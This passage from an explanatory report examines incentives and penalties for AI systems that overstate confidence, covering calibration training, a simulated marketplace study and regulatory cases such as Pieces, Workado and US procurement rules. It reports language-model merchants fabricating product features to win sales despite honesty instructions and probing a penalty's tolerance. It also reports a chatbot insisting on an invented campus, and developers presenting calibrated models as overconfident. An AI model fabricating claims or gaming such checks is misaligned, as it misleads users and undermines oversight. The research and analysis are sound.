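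OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about what a model is uncertain about. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version also drops most detailed rules on style and leaves more to users' preferences. A user's preference for a confident tone could then conflict with honesty, although a model can be brief and direct without overstating its confidence.

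These are statements of intent. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". To find out whether a company keeps such a promise, an outsider needs a comparison of each new model's stated confidence with its accuracy in each subject.

The companies publish some relevant evidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a much older model, for the finding that later training harmed calibration even when accuracy improved. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe presented OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec, whose many defaults include some on honesty and factuality. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the system card Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview assesses calibration among other honesty properties. The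 summary describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

A general honesty score can't replace a calibration measurement, because a model can raise its score by declining to answer more often while remaining just as overconfident in the answers it gives. Companies also choose their own questions and methods, so buyers who want to compare Claude with ChatGPT have to rely on outside tests such as ConfidenceBench.

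### What adoption would cost a developer

Calibration rewards should do little harm to a model's benchmark results, because the model still answers every question and so doesn't lose points by saying "I don't know". In Damani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on maths. A loss of that size could still matter to a company competing for first place, and the losses that *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found with existing methods suggest that the drop is sometimes larger.

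The model also costs more to run. With the analysis of uncertainty, the average HotpotQA response grew from 92 tokens to 249, which adds about 0.16 cents per answer at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's 0.37.

A business customer could easily recover that. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* points out that people can use calibrated scores to decide when to trust a model's decision and when to override it. Suppose a firm pays $1 to have someone check an answer and loses $5 on each uncaught error. Half the model's answers are 90% likely to be right, and the other half are 50% likely to be right.

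| What the model states | What the firm checks | Cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer, and the firm believes it | Nothing | 30 errors × $5 = $150 |
| 95% for every answer, and the firm knows that only 70% are right | Everything | 100 checks × $1 = $100 |
| 90% for one half and 50% for the other | The less certain half | 50 checks × $1 + 5 errors × $5 = $75 |

Calibration saves money here even for a firm that recognizes the overclaiming, because the firm can tell which answers need checking. Developers can benefit similarly. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times, and found that weighting its votes by stated confidence gave better accuracy than a simple majority.

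Companies are most likely to lose sales by adopting calibrated confidence in consumer chatbots, because users rarely pay for checks or keep a record of errors, and hedges can make an answer less persuasive. But a company can train a model to estimate its confidence accurately without showing users the estimates. It could use the probabilities to pick the best of several answers, then present that answer confidently and without hedges. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' two-stage method would make this easy, since a company can change the wording without repeating the training. The product would gain most of the technical benefits of calibration but still overclaim to its users. Anthropic's constitution forbids this, and a benchmark that grades only the answers would not detect it.

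## Penalties for false claims in a simulated market and in law

A developer that breaks its promise to state calibrated confidence loses little unless customers, platforms or courts penalize it. El and Zou trained models to win sales and included no such penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one to a simulated online marketplace in which the platform never learns which claims are true.

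### Merchants with something to invent

Each merchant is a language model that writes a listing for a product from a real brand's catalogue. It sees its rivals' listings and some of the product's true attributes, and it can add other attributes. An added attribute counts as a fabrication if the catalogue doesn't support it. For example, a merchant that knows only that its jacket is nylon and has a hood might see rivals advertising waterproof jackets and add "waterproof". If the jacket happens to be waterproof, the claim doesn't count as a fabrication even though the merchant had no evidence for it, so the measure misses some unjustified certainty.

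Yang and colleagues had four language models act as shoppers in the simulated market and choose between an honest listing and the same listing with invented features. The shoppers couldn't check the claims. Gemma 3 27B, the least credulous shopper, chose the listing with a single invented feature 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95% of the time.

The researchers then tried six ways of instructing merchants to be honest, including a polite request, a strict ban and an appeal to ethics. The table shows the range of fabrication rates across the four models.

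| Competitive pressure in the instructions | No honesty instruction | With an honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Beat rivals on attractiveness | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Don't omit any attribute that rivals advertise | 65–88% | 52–83% |

The most effective wording was a warning that false claims would bring complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty. Under the first kind of pressure, it cut the fabricated share of additions to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the share was still 72% for Llama 3.3 70B and 81% for Gemma.

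These merchants had conflicting instructions. Under the first kind of pressure, they were told that beating competitors was their "ONLY objective", and under the second, to ignore "generic disclaimers", so a merchant that fabricated was partly doing as instructed. The results show that models asked to be honest can still fabricate when they are also told to make sales. Competition did not always lead to fabrication, which was negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals'.

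### How the complaint penalty works

The platform can't tell whether a jacket is waterproof, but it can count complaints. In the model, the complaint rate is

D = p_d H + p_f (1 − H) + noise

where H is the harm from fabrication, which can be read as the share of buyers the merchant misleads. It rises with the merchant's reputation, because trusted merchants reach more buyers. A misled buyer complains with probability p_d, and a satisfied buyer complains by mistake with probability p_f.

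After each round, the platform lowers the merchant's reputation, r, by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, because buyers scrutinise their claims less and so complain less often. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and gradually recovers. Merchants see it as a rating out of five stars. Buyers prefer well-rated merchants, so a lower rating means fewer sales in later rounds.

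Yang and colleagues set τ to about 0.075 and λ to about 3.6. Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers and 30% of misled buyers complain, and that c is 0.5 (the 30% and the 0.5 are invented). An honest five-star merchant has a complaint rate of 5%, which is below the tolerance τ, so it receives no penalty. A five-star merchant that misleads 80% of its buyers has a complaint rate of 25%. Its penalty is 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.175 = 0.40, which takes it from five stars to three in one round.

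The tolerance protects honest merchants, who kept all their sales under this rule. Without the tolerance they kept 89%, and under a strong flat penalty they kept 91%. To compare policies, the researchers added the share of buyers misled to the share of sales that honest merchants lost. Of the seven policies, the new penalty had the lowest total for all four models.

### What made merchants stop

The penalty alone barely reduced fabrication. Merchants lost sales but kept making things up, apparently because they didn't connect the lost sales to the fabrication. They changed their behavior only when the researchers also gave them a note after their reputation fell. In the note, the researchers blamed the fall on whatever the merchant had changed in its last listing and told the merchant to reverse that change.

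When the note stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the note appeared only after a drop in reputation, merchants started fabricating again once their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because a generic note given at the same moments had no effect. But the generic note didn't tell merchants to reverse anything, so merchants given the real note may have just been following its instruction. Giving the real note to merchants that had lost no sales would help separate the two explanations.

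Selection can reduce fabrication even if no merchant learns, because the penalty moves sales from merchants that fabricate to those that don't. This lowers the fabricators' growth factor in the market-share equation. Sellers could then copy the honest listings that do well. The simulation doesn't show how far this would go, because it ran for only five or six rounds and the comparison of policies used merchants that received the note.

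### Ways around the penalty

A careful merchant can mislead some buyers for free. It avoids any penalty as long as the share it misleads stays below

(τ − p_f)/(p_d − p_f)

With a tolerance of 7.5%, and 5% of buyers who were not misled complaining by mistake, the merchant can mislead 10% of buyers without exceeding the tolerance if three in ten misled buyers complain, and 17% if two in ten do. If no more than 7.5% of misled buyers complain, the merchant can mislead everyone.

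Language models were bad at exploiting this tolerance. When Yang and colleagues told the merchant models that it existed but didn't give its value, the models exceeded it, fabricating 47% to 77% of their additions, and their reputations fell sharply. They still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

The platform also has to know how many complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues propose estimating this from the merchants with the fewest complaints, which works if nearly honest merchants are the largest group. In a market where most merchants fabricate, the estimate could be too high, and the platform would forgive too much. The rate at which scrutiny falls as reputation rises is also an assumption, because the platform can't observe it. The researchers leave reputations that span several platforms and collusion between merchants to future work, and their model doesn't include fake complaints from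 rivals.

The most important assumption for AI products is that buyers find out when they have been misled. Someone who buys a "waterproof" jacket will notice if it leaks, but someone who buys a shirt falsely labelled "organic" may not find out. The penalty for being wrong depends on feedback about accuracy, as it did in Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advisors.

The experiment also penalises falsehood rather than overconfidence, since its merchants state attributes without giving a probability. A similar penalty could still favour calibrated chatbots if users complained less about mistakes that came with a warning. Users might do so, since errors did more damage to confident witnesses than to uncertain ones in the experiments on witnesses.

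### An error rate of one in 100,000

Governments have also penalised overstated accuracy, so far mainly in advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals gave the company patient data in real time. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated and concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024).

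Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The company denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It pointed out that the agreement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance" with no financial penalty, that it would expire after five years, and that the attorney general could end it after one.

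Pieces also argued that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations by severity, so Pieces had developed its own. An advertised rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the company counts as severe. Even with an agreed definition, a customer would have great difficulty checking the claim. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Finding none in 1,000 summaries would show only that the rate was probably below 0.3%.

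### A detector that was 98% accurate on the wrong text

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. From at least November 2022 until about June 2024, the company claimed on its website that the tool was 98% or 98.3% accurate, according to the *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law.

Workado used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and released publicly. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised it for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from other chatbots, but relied on the students' results for academic text and did no tests of its own. The students' best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, so Workado's claim was about 24 percentage points too high for the writing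 its customers submitted.

The FTC also compared the tool to a coin toss, because it caught only 53.2% of non-academic AI-written text. The comparison is a little unfair. If both figures come from a test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the tool correctly identified about 96% of the human writing, while a coin toss would identify half.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must follow that rule and preserve its test data for 20 years. It also had to email subscribers about the settlement, but the order lists no fine or refunds.

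Two advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to require independent testing, but it declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. Its notice about the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), also described a duty to publish a summary of the evidence on product pages, but the final order does not include that duty.

When the FTC announced the case, an official argued a version of the selection hypothesis for advertising, that misleading claims about AI harm competition by making it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers (Federal Trade Commission, April 2025).

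### Rules that reach individual answers

Neither case was about how certain a product sounds in a particular answer. A company could advertise its chatbot's accuracy honestly and still sell a chatbot that states every answer as fact.

An American procurement rule comes closest to covering this. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, is mainly about ideological bias, but it also requires language models bought by federal agencies to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025)). National security systems can be exempt.

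In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to put the requirement into contracts and give staff a way to report answers that break it. Agencies can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix the problem. They may also ask for test results on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which could show whether a model becomes less certain when it should. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

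The wording became weaker in at least one contract. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) mentions acknowledging uncertainty in its definitions, but its contract clause calls for accurate outputs "with documented limitations". Contractors must also not misrepresent the limits of a system's reliability, and the department can withhold payment if they fail to correct a breach. A vendor could arguably comply by documenting those limits in a manual, even if its chatbot never expresses uncertainty.

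In April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations of DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI without finding an infringement, after the companies agreed to display permanent warnings about hallucinations below their chat windows. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority had argued that people need this information to choose between competing AI products. But a permanent warning, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't help users tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

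Courts have held businesses liable for false answers from their chatbots, rather than for overconfident ones. In 2024, a Canadian ruling made Air Canada honour its chatbot's mistaken promise of a discount, as GZERO Media reported. In 2026, a German appeal court held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's misrepresentations, rejecting the defence that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026).

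A Chinese case involved behavior much closer to overconfidence. In June 2025, a chatbot invented a university campus and insisted that it existed when the user, surnamed Liang, objected. Once Liang produced evidence, the chatbot promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone. Liang sued and lost. The court found that the provider had taken reasonable care by using common methods to improve accuracy and by warning users that answers might be wrong (Song and Wang). The chatbot's promise did not bind the company, as Gowling WLG notes, so the company did not have to pay the promised compensation.

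No rule or ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to penalise a developer specifically because its chatbot's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy.

### Who notices, how soon and who pays

| Penalty | Who detects the false claim | How soon | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated marketplace | Buyers who complain | After each round | The merchant, in lost sales |
| Pieces settlement | State investigators | After the product was in hospitals | The company, through disclosure duties but no fine |
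| Workado order | The FTC, using the students' published tests | 33 months after the earliest known adverts | The company, through notices and record-keeping but no fine |
| US procurement rules | Agency staff who report answers | After a warning and time to fix the problem | The vendor, in withheld payments or a lost contract |

Delay in stopping a claim matters because a sales advantage compounds. With the 5% monthly advantage from the market-share example, an even split of the market would become 72% to 28% over the roughly 19 months that Workado's claims ran. An order that only stops the claim lets the company keep the customers it gained.

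Investigators can, however, find faults that customers never would. The FTC could compare Workado's advertised figure with test results, without relying on users to notice the errors. Complaints work faster but depend on what buyers notice, so they are better at catching broken code than slightly inflated confidence. A platform could combine the two approaches by checking a random sample of answers and lowering a product's ranking if its stated confidence was too high.

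Legal penalties could also discourage developers from stating confidence at all. A developer whose chatbot displays "95% confident" gives regulators a figure to test, as Workado did with its 98.3%. Developers could avoid this by having the chatbot answer flatly, and Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers about as much as on emphatic ones. The Hangzhou ruling adds to the problem by crediting providers for a general warning, however certain the answer above it sounds. A rule against overconfidence would therefore have to treat an unhedged answer as a claim of near certainty and check how often such answers are right.
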